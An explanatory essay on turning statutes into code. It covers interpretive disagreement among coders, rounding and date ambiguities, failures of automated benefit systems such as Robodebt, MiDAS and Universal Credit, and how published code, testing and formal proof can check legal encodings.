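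### Reading a statute with its regulator's guide

Lawyers who take much longer to encode a law still have to choose between interpretations. In *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) describe how three legally trained coders encoded an Australian financial services statute in a project with the company Realta Logic. The 2019 Act requires companies that issue financial products to state which consumers each product is meant for and why. The coders also encoded the regulator ASIC's guide to how it interprets the Act.

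The study helps explain why competent people encode the same law differently, though it did not measure how far its coders agreed. Burdon and colleagues adapt three "mindsets" from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword. A coder with a technocratic mindset looks for a technological way to achieve the law's purpose. One with a coherentist mindset tries to keep the law consistent and stable, and one with a regulatory-instrumental mindset asks whether a rule will achieve its policy aim.

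Suppose the guide is more specific than the Act about some duty. A coherentist coder would probably keep the guide's version separate, because guidance cannot change what the Act requires. A coder concerned mainly with policy might include the guide's version in the program, because it tells companies what the regulator expects. The two programs would give a company different warnings, even though neither coder had misread the Act or the guide.

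Burdon and colleagues conclude that complex legislation needs a combination of mindsets. That seems right, but a team still has to decide which one should prevail when they conflict. They also cite an older analysis that found 48 possible interpretations of a two-sentence provision, all from ambiguity in its structure. A team cannot debate every possibility, so most choices will probably go unnoticed unless somebody compares two encodings.

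### Whether arithmetic has one correct encoding

A sceptic could reply that this applies only to laws full of open-textured terms, and that a provision that only counts or calculates should have one correct encoding.

The redrafted benefit clause is a fair test, because its drafting team worked hard on the arithmetic. It pays people whose weekly income is below 400, and it counts monthly pay, for each week, as twelve fifty-seconds of the monthly amount. Take a claimant who earns 1,733 a month and meets the other condition:

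| What the program does | Weekly income | Is payment due? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the exact figure | 399.92... | Yes |
| Rounds the result to a whole number | 400 | No |
| Stores twelve fifty-seconds as 0.231 | 400.32 | No |
| Stores twelve fifty-seconds as 0.23 | 398.59 | Yes |

The sceptic can reasonably answer that the clause contains nothing about rounding, so the program should not round, and the two refusals are mistakes.

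That answer does not work for the payment itself, because nobody can pay a fraction of the smallest coin. If an award comes to 33.335 a week, rounding each week gives 133.36 over four weeks, while rounding the total gives 133.34. The difference of 0.02 is trivial for one claimant but comes to 20,000 for a million. If the law does not specify when to round, the programmer has to decide.

Merigoux and others examined French housing benefits in 2023 and found small programming decisions that were also policy decisions. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) calls these interpretive "micro-choices". Merigoux and others used legal analysis and interviews, and did not compare the outputs of different programs. Comparing outputs reveals a choice only when two programmers made it differently, while a lawyer who reads the code against the statute can also find a choice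 that every programmer made the same way.

Allocating seats in an election is also arithmetic, and a small choice in how to read the law can decide who gets a seat. Bae reports that Coppola (2026) applied competing readings of Italy's electoral law to the votes from 2022. The readings produced different sets of deputies, and one of them matched the official result.

An invented election with ten seats shows how this can happen. Party A has 714 votes and Party B has 385, so there are 109.9 votes per seat. A wins six seats with 54.6 votes left over, and B wins three with 55.3 left over. B has more votes left over, so it gets the last seat. If the program drops the fraction and uses 109 votes per seat, A has 60 left over and B has 58, so A gets the last seat. A law that requires officials to divide the votes by the seats, without mentioning fractions, permits either program.

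Dates can cause the same trouble, as Bae's own study shows. Korean companies that count as small or medium-sized get tax, finance and procurement benefits. When the government changed the size limits in 2015, a transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. That date is precise, but lawyers can disagree about the companies' status after it. The general law gives companies that outgrow the category a three-year grace period. On one reading, the protected companies then entered that period, and on the other they lost their status immediately.

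Bae compared both readings with the status that listed companies had declared in their annual reports, covering 10,901 company-years. The readings gave different answers in 189 of these, and in 130 of those the declared status matched the reading under which a company loses its status immediately. Bae rightly does not treat this as settling the question, since companies can also misread the law. The transitional provision appears in an addendum, so an encoder who worked only from the main text would miss the dispute.

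Most cases come out the same under any sensible encoding of an arithmetic provision. The 189 disputed company-years are less than 2% of the total. But an average accuracy figure would hide them, and they matter a great deal to the companies concerned. The disputes tend to occur in predictable places, such as thresholds, changeover dates and the last seat, so a team can look for them.

### How a team can measure and reduce disagreement

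Witt and colleagues recommend agreeing on key terms before coding begins, following common naming conventions and breaking the text into small pieces. They also recommend that coders read each provision in the context of the whole Act and consider its purpose before writing code, then test the result against court decisions. In their project, the coders put an asterisk on atoms that needed human judgement. They worked in pairs, with one person reviewing each line as the other typed it.

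This is good advice for producing code that fits together. It is less good for finding out where the law is doubtful, because people who agree on terms early may never discover that they would have disagreed. If the three Australian coders had adopted "research or study" as a single atom at a meeting, their code would have matched perfectly on that point, and nobody would have had a reason to check what the court had said. A team that can afford it should therefore start with some independent coding:

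1. Choose a few important provisions and have two people encode them without consulting each other. They will need a common list of the facts in a case file so that both programs can run on the same cases. Keep the facts on that list small and specific, and let either coder add to it.
2. Run both programs on ordinary cases, on cases just either side of each threshold and date, and on cases with missing facts. Count how often the results differ, not how much the code does. A solver can search for such cases automatically, as researchers have done with encodings written by language models.
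3. For each difference, find out whether one coder made a mistake or the law allows both readings. Correct the mistakes. Take the open choices to someone with the authority to make them, and write down the answers.
4. Treat those answers as the target. *ICAIL 2021* suggests choosing an intended interpretation and testing the code against it, which any number of coders can do without writing identical rules.
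5. Agree on shared terms and encode the rest. Later, repeat the independent exercise on new provisions, since the Dhaka students' agreement fell by more than half once nobody was monitoring them.

If two programs agree on every test case, the team knows that its coders read the law consistently, but not that they read it correctly. *ICAIL 2021* argues instead that an interpretation becomes authoritative because people agree on it, and that courts are needed only when they don't. This reasonably describes law in general, since officials apply most provisions for years without a lawsuit. But two coders in one office are a very small part of the public, and the people who would object to their reading have usually not seen it.

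Coders who work together also tend to have the same training and instructions and to overlook the same things. Bae warns that a program can score well only because it shares its grader's reading, and two colleagues who check each other's work can approve it for the same reason. Thirteen of Escher's fifteen teams mishandled a point on which every court agrees. If two teams had built tools that stopped at the first "yes", a debtor with both child support and a student loan could have received the same incomplete advice from both tools.

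## Benefit systems whose code departed from the statute

When an agency applies an encoding to real claims, one misreading of the law can leave everyone in the same position with unpaid rent or a debt notice. The best-documented cases come from Australia, Britain and the United States. In some, programmers got the law wrong. In others, officials chose a method the statute did not allow, or the code correctly followed a faulty regulation.

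### Wrong rules in Colorado

In September 2004, Colorado launched a single computer system to decide claims for Medicaid (public health insurance), food stamps and cash aid. The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron found in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system by April 2007. One imposed income and asset limits on Medicaid patients with breast or cervical cancer, which the law did not authorise. Another cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. According to Citron, the system made hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions.

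Probably no one with authority decided that cancer patients should meet an income limit. The programmer may have reused a test that applies to other Medicaid patients and missed the exception. But the effect on patients was the same as if the legislature had enacted a new limit. Citron objects that programmers were in effect making policy without the public notice and comment that a new rule would normally need.

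Code can also become wrong when the law changes and the code does not. In *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, describes an automated process that cancelled the payments of jobseekers who had not met their obligations. In April 2022, a change in the law gave officials discretion over these cancellations, but the agencies did not update the process. By July 2024, they had cancelled the payments of 964 people without properly considering their circumstances. Changing "must cancel" to "may cancel" is a small amendment, but it requires the program to stop and hand the file to a person.

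### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Social Security Act's income tests had applied to each fortnight since 2010. Someone with irregular work could therefore be entitled to a different amount every two weeks, and recipients had to report their income that often.

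The scheme checked those reports against tax records, which covered longer periods, often a whole year. The system divided the total income evenly into fortnights, a method known as income averaging. If the average was higher than the income a person had reported, the system sent a letter asking them to confirm or correct the figures. Some people had to find payslips from several years earlier. If they sent nothing, or not enough, the system treated the average as correct and issued a debt. The government then took money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, and also used private debt collectors.

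Suppose the maximum benefit is 500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn 400 before it falls (the free area) and then loses half of anything earned above that (a 50% taper). A woman earns 2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other 13 with no earnings at all. She correctly receives 500 each time. The averaging works like this:

1. Her tax record shows 26,000 for the year. Divided by 26, that is 1,000 a fortnight.
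2. This is 600 above the free area, so the benefit falls by 300, to 200.
3. She received 500, so the system finds an overpayment of 300 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or 3,900 in all.

In fact she owes nothing. Two other people with the same tax record, who also received 500 for 13 fortnights, would get the same bill:

| Who earned the 26,000 | True overpayment | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|
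| The woman who earned it all while off benefit | 0 | 3,900 |
| A man who earned 1,000 every fortnight and reported none of it | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| A man who earned it all while on benefit and reported none of it | 6,500 | 3,900 |

Averaging gives the right answer only for the man with steady pay. It produces a false debt for the woman and misses 2,600 that the last man owes. A better formula would not have helped, because entitlement under the statute depends on when people earned the money, which the annual total does not show.

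The court's declarations in 2021 were limited in the same way. The court declared a debt invalid if the government had relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate. The declarations did not cover averaging supported by such evidence, for example a contract for a fixed salary. Robodebt treated a person's failure to reply as if it were that evidence. The nationality program had a similar weakness, since under negation as failure a missing document could count against someone.

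The department could have run the scheme lawfully by using the tax record to decide whom to ask, and then working out any debt from payslips. It did this for many people who replied. The 2021 settlement left out about 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action, largely because officials had calculated their debts from payslips, bank statements and similar records.

### An official decision

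The Department of Human Services designed the scheme, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy under the Act. According to the Australian legal magazine LSJ, Social Services received advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Document library* also lists an internal advice from that December, with the description "stating not within legislation".

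The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the Royal Commission's account of what followed. In February 2015, officials sent ministers a minute that passed on advice that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed it on 20 February. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and stated that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income.

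The Royal Commission called that statement false. It found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he never asked why the legal position had apparently reversed within weeks. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

Robodebt was an official decision, not a programmer's mistake. A programmer who divided a year's pay by 26 was doing what the department wanted, so testing the code against the department's specification would have found no error.

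Some officials believed that averaging income was valid. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports a former general manager's testimony to the Royal Commission that this was the department's position at the time. The law required more than an estimate. An average can be a sensible estimate for someone with a steady job, but as the judge wrote in 2021, it should have been obvious that many people on benefits do not earn a constant income.

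### From tribunal decisions to the Amato case

By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, had rejected averaged tax data as the basis for a debt in about 29 rulings. Each ruling applied only to one person's case. The department kept using the method to produce debts for other people and did not ask a court to settle the question.

The Ombudsman also investigated in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, partly by leaving the 2014 legal advice out of a response. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz prepared a draft advice that averaging was not legal. The Canberra Times reports that one official testified that she told a deputy secretary about the draft and he replied, "it's legal - it's really clear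 that it's legal". A woman's test case in the Federal Court might have settled whether averaging was legal, but the department recalculated her debt from her actual income and avoided a ruling.

Deanna Amato's case finally led the government to concede. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) describes how the government claimed $2,754 from her, sent letters to an old address, added a penalty when she did not reply and took her tax refund. She had not known about the debt. Neilson's *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (2023) reports that in September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser on such questions, advised that debts like hers had no proper legal basis.

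On 27 November 2019 the government agreed to court orders that the debt, the 10% penalty and the seizure of the refund were unlawful. According to the orders, as reported in The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, there was "no probative material" to support the assumption that she had earned the same amount every fortnight. In other words, nothing in the file made it more likely than not that she owed the money.

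### What Robodebt cost

Katherine Prygodicz and five others had started a class action eight days before Amato's victory. The class action established that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The government withdrew the debts, promised to refund the money, and paid another $112 million in the 2021 settlement.

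The judge who approved that settlement saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission, which began in August 2022 and reported in July 2023, then made thousands of documents public. Class action members used them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. In June 2026 the court set aside the first settlement's main orders and approved a second one, worth up to $548.5 million on top of the $112 million. Of this, $475 million is for compensation, $60 million for administration and $13.5 million for legal costs.

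About 116,000 people have registered for the new payments. Most can choose between a fixed sum of $1,000 or $1,750 and an individual assessment, although people who never repaid anything must first show that the debt harmed them. The settlement also covers people who suffered psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a false debt contributed to the death. The administrators expect to finish paying in July 2028. Because the case was settled, no court has decided after a trial whether officials knowingly broke the law.

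The 2015 budget package had been expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. Instead, the government gave up the averaged debts and agreed to pay up to $660.5 million more. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six people the Royal Commission referred to it engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four did not. Morrison was one of the six, and Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* notes that the commission made no corruption finding against him.

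### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan had used a similar shortcut two years earlier. In October 2013 its unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. State law reserved fraud penalties for people who had intentionally given false information or concealed something. The agency could demand the benefits back, with a penalty of up to four times their value.

The federal appeals court's 2019 decision in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* describes the claims against the system. When an employer's figures did not match a claimant's, MiDAS could spread a quarter's pay evenly across its weeks, so wages from before a layoff seemed to overlap with benefits received after it. The agency sent the claimant a short multiple-choice questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. If the claimant did not reply, the system automatically found fraud. Many people never saw the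 questionnaire, because the agency had sent it to an old address or an online account they no longer used.

An encoder should leave the word "intentionally" to an official, because applying it requires a judgement about what someone knew. MiDAS instead tested whether the claimant had answered in time. When Michigan reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated fraud findings, it reversed 93% of them. A few unusual cases can hardly explain such a high rate, and checking 50 files before launch would probably have exposed the problem.

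The appeals court let claims against several agency employees proceed, because people have a right to notice and a chance to respond before the state takes their property. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court held that claimants could also sue the state for damages under the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

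### Two paydays in one month

In the British case, the program followed the regulations. Universal Credit depends on a claimant's earnings over a monthly "assessment period", which starts on the day of the month when they first claimed. Under regulation 54, the calculation is based on "the actual amounts received in that period". Parents and some people with health conditions also have a work allowance, an amount they can earn before the benefit starts to fall.

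Danielle Johnson was a dinner lady at a school that paid her on the last working day of each month. She had claimed on 31 August 2017, so each of her assessment periods began on the last day of a month. In 2018 a claimant with these dates was paid on 28 February and then, because Easter fell at the end of March, on 29 March. Both payments fell in the assessment period from 28 February to 30 March, so the system counted two months' wages in that period and none in the next.

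Suppose a claimant earns 1,000 a month, has an allowance of 200 and loses 63% of everything above it.

| | First period | Second period | Total deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payday in each | 63% of 800 = 504 | 63% of 800 = 504 | 1,008 |
| Two paydays, then none | 63% of 1,800 = 1,134 | 0 | 1,134 |

She loses 126, which is 63% of the allowance she could not use in the second period, assuming her maximum award is at least 1,134. If it were only 950, the deduction would stop there and she would be 58 better off over the two months, so the rule could arbitrarily help or hurt claimants.

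The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) records that a claimant paid on the last day of the month missed the allowance four times in 2018. At that year's rate of £192, the loss was about £484, and Johnson herself reported losing £500 over a year. Monthly swings in the award also did harm. Another claimant, Erin Barrett, was awarded more than £900 for some periods and £55 for another, and fell about £1,800 behind with her rent. A third, Claire Woods, temporarily gave up a planned career in the health service because its payday would have clashed with her assessment period.

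The courts disagreed about where the fault lay. In 2019 a lower court held that the department had misread regulation 54, which would mean the software was applying the wrong law. The court thought that an amount "based on" receipts could be adjusted when a payment really belonged to another month.

The Court of Appeal rejected this reading "with some reluctance". Many claimants receive bonuses, commission or lump sums for work spread over several months, and the lower court's reading left unclear which of these to adjust. The appeal judges also considered that the department meant to automate the system, so that a computer could calculate awards without an official's judgement, and they treated this as a reason to prefer a reading that suited software. The court could properly consider the plan to automate because it was part of the regulation's purpose. However, an agency could abuse this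 argument by building the system first and then citing it as evidence of what the law meant.

The claimants still won, because the court held that it was irrational for the minister not to add an exception for a common and predictable problem, particularly when Universal Credit was supposed to encourage work. The department's lawyer accepted that the result was arbitrary and that no policy reason supported it. Records from 2011 and 2012 contained no evidence that anyone had explained the problem to the minister. The minister had suggested letting monthly-paid claimants align their assessment periods with their paydays, but officials later dropped the idea.

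The department argued that a fix would be too expensive. Its lowest estimate for a new version of the calculator was about £7.35 million, excluding the cost of delays. Changing an award by hand would take an official about an hour and a half each time. Perhaps 85,000 claimants were affected, so the new version would cost about £86 each, less than the £121 that a parent with the lower allowance lost each time the problem occurred in 2018. The judges did not accept that it was impossible to program the system to detect a payday that had moved because of a weekend. Meers's *Fatally upsetting the computer* takes its title from the court's remark that earlier amendments had not done so.

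According to Osborne's *UC and ‘double payment’ of wages*, new rules took effect on 16 November 2020 that let the department allocate one of the two payments to another period. Disputes about earlier awards continued. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, an Upper Tribunal judge set aside four decisions from 2020 as unlawful and told the department to remake them.

### Four kinds of departure and their warning signs

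Someone reviewing a benefits system needs to know what kind of fault to look for, because each leaves different evidence.

| Kind | What has gone wrong | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Coding error | The code differs from the law, though nobody decided that it should | Staff cannot say which provision a rule comes from, or a group with its own exception gets the ordinary result |
| Unauthorised policy choice | Somebody in charge chose a method that the law does not allow | Lawyers say the plan needs legislation and it goes ahead without any, or the agency keeps losing appeals and avoids a court ruling |
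| Harmful regulation | The code follows a regulation that works against the purpose of the Act | The code passes its tests, but officials cannot give a policy reason for the result |
| Data mismatch | The data measures something other than the fact the law asks about | The data covers a different period or uses a different date or definition, and complaints come mostly from people whose pay is irregular |

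The kind of fault also determines who can correct it. A programmer can fix a coding error if a lawyer confirms what the rule should be. An unauthorised policy has to stop until the legislature approves it. A minister can amend a harmful regulation, as happened after *Johnson*. Fixing a data mismatch may require a new data source or an extra question to the claimant.

Most of the large failures combine several faults. Robodebt had a data mismatch, because it used annual data for a fortnightly test, and it became an unauthorised policy choice when officials went ahead after lawyers had warned them about it. If parliament had legalised averaging in 2015, the scheme would have been lawful, but the law itself would then have caused the harm, because the woman with 13 fortnights of work would still have received a bill for 3,900.

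*Johnson* also involved a data problem. In its guidance, the tax authority told employers who paid early because of a weekend or holiday to report the normal payday. If Johnson's employer had done so, the two payments might have fallen in separate periods, although the guidance was less clear for someone whose contract specified the last working day. A department official assumed in evidence that employers would report the normal date. A sample of real payroll records would have shown whether they did.

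Unauthorised choices are the hardest to find by reading code, because the code matches its specification. The evidence is in legal advice, budget papers and tribunal decisions, which the people who check software seldom see. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that Cabinet receive any legal advice on that question with the proposal. It also recommended that agencies alert senior officials to tribunal decisions that raise significant legal issues, and that legal advice not stay in draft for more than three months without a recorded reason. If the government had followed these rules in 2015, Cabinet would have seen the advice before it approved the scheme.

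A reviewer can find a data mismatch before launch, without any real cases, by trying to invent two people for whom the program would have identical records but who are entitled to different amounts, like the woman and the steady earner with the same tax record. If such a pair exists, the program will be wrong about at least one of them unless it is given another fact that distinguishes them.

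## Checking an encoding by publication, testing and proof

Anyone who compared the code with the law could have seen some of the faults in these benefit systems, such as Colorado's asset limit for cancer patients. Other faults, like Robodebt's averaging, were what the agency had asked for. An agency can let outsiders read its code, test the code on cases with known answers, or prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. The stronger checks catch more programming errors, but none of them can show whether the agency read the law correctly.

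### Publishing the code

France's tax administration, the DGFiP, calculates income tax with a program written mostly in M, a language it devised in 1990. It published most of the M rules after many freedom-of-information requests. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) reports that the DGFiP withheld 35,000 lines of C code that run the M rules several times, for instance when a calculation involves more than one tax year. The DGFiP feared that a taxpayer could exploit a flaw in the C code by entering malicious data. Without that code, nobody outside the DGFiP could fully reproduce a tax bill.

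Even the published rules were hard to use, because M behaves differently from other languages. A box left blank on the tax form counts as zero when the program adds it to a number, but if the program multiplies by it, the result is blank. To round a positive number, M adds 0.50005 and drops the fraction. Most programs add 0.5 instead, so 100.49996 becomes 101 in M but 100 elsewhere. The difference is trivial, but an outsider who doesn't know the rule cannot tell whether a mismatch comes from rounding or from a real mistake.

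Merigoux and the others needed more than a year to work this out. They invented households, typed their details into the DGFiP's online simulator by hand and adjusted their own version until the results matched. This persuaded officials to take them seriously, and the DGFiP eventually let them read the secret code in its offices, provided they took nothing away.

A French government agency had already tried to work around the secrecy by rewriting the tax and benefit system in another language, Python. This became OpenFisca, which several online simulators use. Merigoux and colleagues point out that OpenFisca's results do not bind the tax administration and that it leaves out some unusual cases.

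PolicyEngine does similar work in the United States. Its developers encode several years' tax rules by hand and compare the results with TAXSIM, a long-established research calculator. When Bae ran 2,000 invented US tax returns, applying the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of them, so it is important to keep the years separate. But TAXSIM is also an encoding, and it approximates one of the rules on exemptions. Agreement between the two groups of experts is good evidence against a slip but weaker evidence of what a court would decide.

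Public code is most useful to people who have their own encoding to compare it with. Merigoux and others found an error this way when they encoded French family benefits in Catala, a programming language for statutes. They report that the error was in the official implementation, but Bae writes that the Catala version matched the official simulator and exposed a rule missing from OpenFisca.

### Who can use published code

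Here is a simplified line from the French income tax program:

`if V_0AC + V_0AM + 0 > 1 then error A031`

The code rejects a form on which someone has ticked both "single" and "married". The seemingly pointless `+ 0` makes the program count blank boxes as zero. Taxpayers and most lawyers could not be expected to work this out. Most programmers could, with some help, but they would not know whether the tax code treats a recent widow as single. Finding a legal error in published code therefore usually takes a programmer and a lawyer working together, which in practice means a university group, an advocacy organisation, a software company or a legislature's research staff.

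Few of these people have standing, the right to bring a case, because courts and tribunals generally hear from the person whose payment or tax bill is at stake. A researcher who finds a wrong rule can write to the agency or to a newspaper, but the claimant who could appeal probably doesn't know the rule exists. Publication will probably help most where an organisation such as a legal aid office has both clients and a programmer, or where the agency has to respond to error reports from anyone.

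When an agency keeps its code secret, outsiders can still try invented cases on a public calculator, if there is one. But they cannot tell which rule produced a result, and the calculator may cover only part of the system. The DGFiP's simplified simulator accepts a little over 200 inputs, while the full program has about 2,450, so outsiders cannot use the simulator to examine a rule that depends on any of the missing inputs.

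The DGFiP's worry about security was reasonable, but it justified replacing the C code, not keeping tax rules secret indefinitely. The researchers designed a small language called M++ to do the same job, partly so that the DGFiP could publish the result.

If a contract lets a private supplier own the code, the agency may be unable to publish it, or even to check a rule without paying for the supplier's time. The supplier's programmers may also have too little contact with the law. Merigoux and colleagues describe three attempts to modernise the French military's payroll, which involves 174 bonuses and supplements. The contractors' teams worked with no connection to the statutes. One result was a paycheck for three cents, and the state had to scrap the system. An agency that buys an encoding should insist on the right to publish the rules and the test cases, even if the supplier keeps the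 rest of its software private.

### Testing against official cases

A test compares a program's answer with one worked out independently. The French researchers tested Mlang, their replacement for the DGFiP's compiler, which is the software that turns M rules into a program a computer can run. They used test cases that the DGFiP's lawyers build by hand every year. Of these, 476 were usable with the 2018 rules, and Mlang gave the right result on all of them. According to Bae, it later passed the official tests for the years up to 2021 too.

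The researchers also repeated the tests with numbers stored far more precisely than usual. The results did not change, so loss of precision had not affected the tax in any of those cases. The DGFiP agreed to start replacing its old compiler, and in 2020 the researchers expected Mlang to process all French returns within a few years.

A perfect score on these tests is strong evidence that Mlang reproduces the DGFiP's calculation, but weaker evidence that the calculation is lawful, because the DGFiP's own staff wrote the expected answers. If the lawyers misread a provision, a faithful program will repeat the mistake and still pass.

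The official tests also covered a limited variety of households, and many described situations that the current tax code would reject. The DGFiP had not shared its tests for tax adjusted after an audit. The researchers therefore generated more cases. Random changes to the existing ones gave 1,267 valid tests, but most were too similar to the originals to reveal much. The researchers got better results from a fuzzer, a program that produces large numbers of inputs and keeps the ones that make the software do something new. It produced about 30,000 valid households, which they reduced to 275. These households reached parts of the code that the official tests had never used, and they exposed a few bugs in Mlang itself.

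No lawyer had worked out the tax for these new households, so the researchers could only compare programs with each other. That can reveal where two programs differ, but not which is right or whether both are wrong. The researchers also suggested searching for households with strange results, such as an extremely high marginal tax rate, and showing these cases to lawmakers. This seems a better use for a fuzzer, since it can find law that nobody would have written on purpose. A search for claimants whose awards change sharply from month to month might have found the Universal Credit payday problem before launch.

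### Placing the code beside the law

A tester needs to know which provision to check when an answer looks wrong. Catala makes this easy, because the programmer pastes each paragraph of the statute into the file and writes the code for it directly underneath. When the legislature amends a paragraph, the lines that may need to change are right below it.

The language also has a way to express a general rule with exceptions. US tax law lets people who sell their main home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for married couples who file jointly and meet certain conditions. Slightly simplified, the Catala file might look like this:

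```
[Paragraph (b)(1): the excluded gain may not exceed $250,000]

definition gain_cap equals $250,000

[Paragraph (b)(2)(A): for certain joint returns, read $500,000 instead]

exception definition gain_cap
  under condition paragraph_A_applies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

Both definitions apply to a couple who meet the conditions, and the word `exception` gives the second one priority. If the programmer forgot that word, the program would stop with an error when run on such a couple, because it would have two values for the limit and no way to choose between them. Merigoux and colleagues regard such a conflict as a sign of either a programmer's mistake or a serious flaw in the law. In many ordinary programming languages, the later line would replace the earlier one and nobody would notice. Catala cannot detect a wrong ranking, though, or an exception that the encoder never wrote.

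Yes-or-no conditions in Catala are false unless a rule makes them true. Merigoux and colleagues justify this by saying that conditions are false by default in the law. That is often right, but the same assumption caused trouble in the nationality program, where a person with no documents could look the same as a person with no claim. Other missing values, such as a sum of money, make the program stop, so a reviewer should look hardest at the yes-or-no conditions.

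*package catala*, OCaml's guide for programmers who install Catala, tells them to gather all the relevant laws, orders and past cases before they start. They can turn the finished file into a PDF for lawyers to read. Catala's designers recommend that a programmer and a legal expert write the code together. This takes time, and *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) still describes manual translation as labour-intensive.

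Catala's handbook recommends the language to organisations that run taxes or social benefits, and suggests other tools for anyone who only wants a chatbot that answers basic questions. Researchers have used Catala to encode French family benefits and, more recently, housing benefits. Those encodings show that the language can handle complicated French law, but they are not evidence that a French agency uses it to calculate actual payments.

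*Programming Languages and Law* (2022) argues that clearer languages reduce errors and also give people new ways to understand and debate tax law. The home-sale example supports this on a small scale, because a lawyer who has never programmed could read those lines and object that the conditions in paragraph A are wrong. That would be much harder with `V_0AC`.

### What a proof establishes

Formal verification is mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a program meets its specification. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases somebody runs, a proof covers every case the specification describes.

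The income test in the redrafted benefit clause is simple enough to show the difference. For a monthly salary *m*, the specification is:

> The claimant passes if, and only if, 12*m*/52 < 400.

Multiplying both sides by 52 gives 12*m* < 20,800. A program that stores salaries as whole pennies and makes this comparison exactly is therefore right for every salary. If the programmer instead stores 12/52 as 0.231, the proof fails, because the program wrongly refuses anyone who earns between about 1,731.60 and 1,733.33 a month. A tester could easily miss a gap that small, but a solver searching for a counterexample would find it.

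The original clause left open whether "income" meant gross or take-home pay. If the agency's lawyers had chosen take-home pay, they would have written a different specification, and a programmer could have met it just as exactly. A claimant who earns 1,800 a month before tax and 1,500 after has a weekly income of about 415 on one reading and 346 on the other, so one verified program refuses her and the other accepts her. Both proofs are correct, but they start from specifications that read the law differently.

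Existing proofs for legal programming languages are about the languages, not the law. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko proved that every well-formed program in their model of M ends with a value or an error message. The Catala team proved that the main steps of translating Catala into ordinary code preserve its meaning, so an error in a benefit calculation written in Catala is unlikely to come from the translation. *Programming Languages and Law* describes proving the tax program itself correct as the French researchers' ultimate aim. That would first require an exact specification of French tax law, approved by somebody with authority.

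Until recently, formal verification was too expensive to try because it took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI company and its partner Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). That is more than anyone could read, but Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that people don't need to read such proofs. A small proof checker, which is itself verified, rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the model sometimes writes nonsense.

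The project's specification was easy to agree on because everyone wants a library not to crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs address whether the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply to 239 entry points and to inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of one type of computer. An agency also wants its benefits program not to crash, but a program that refused every claimant without crashing would meet the same specification.

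Software verification specialists have reached a similar conclusion about their own field. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified". An agency that describes a benefits program as formally verified should publish the specification and name the person who approved the interpretation of the law in it.

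Proofs that take little effort could still help before anyone has specified a whole statute. An agency could try to prove a few properties that almost everybody would accept. One might be that moving a payday by one day never changes a claimant's total award for the year, provided that every payment still falls within the year. The original Universal Credit calculation would have failed this test, and the counterexample would have looked a lot like Danielle Johnson's case. This only works if the property is uncontroversial, and an encoder can easily build a disputed reading into a property.

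### Two specifications for one Korean provision

Bae's study of Korean company law is the best illustration so far, because Bae checked a hand-written encoding against records that other people had produced. The records were the 10,901 statements about small or medium-sized status that 1,677 listed companies made in their annual reports for 2015 to 2023. Adding the transitional rules improved the match:

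| What the program includes | Agreement, all years | Agreement, 2015–2017 | Agreement within 20% of the revenue limit |
|---|---|---|---|
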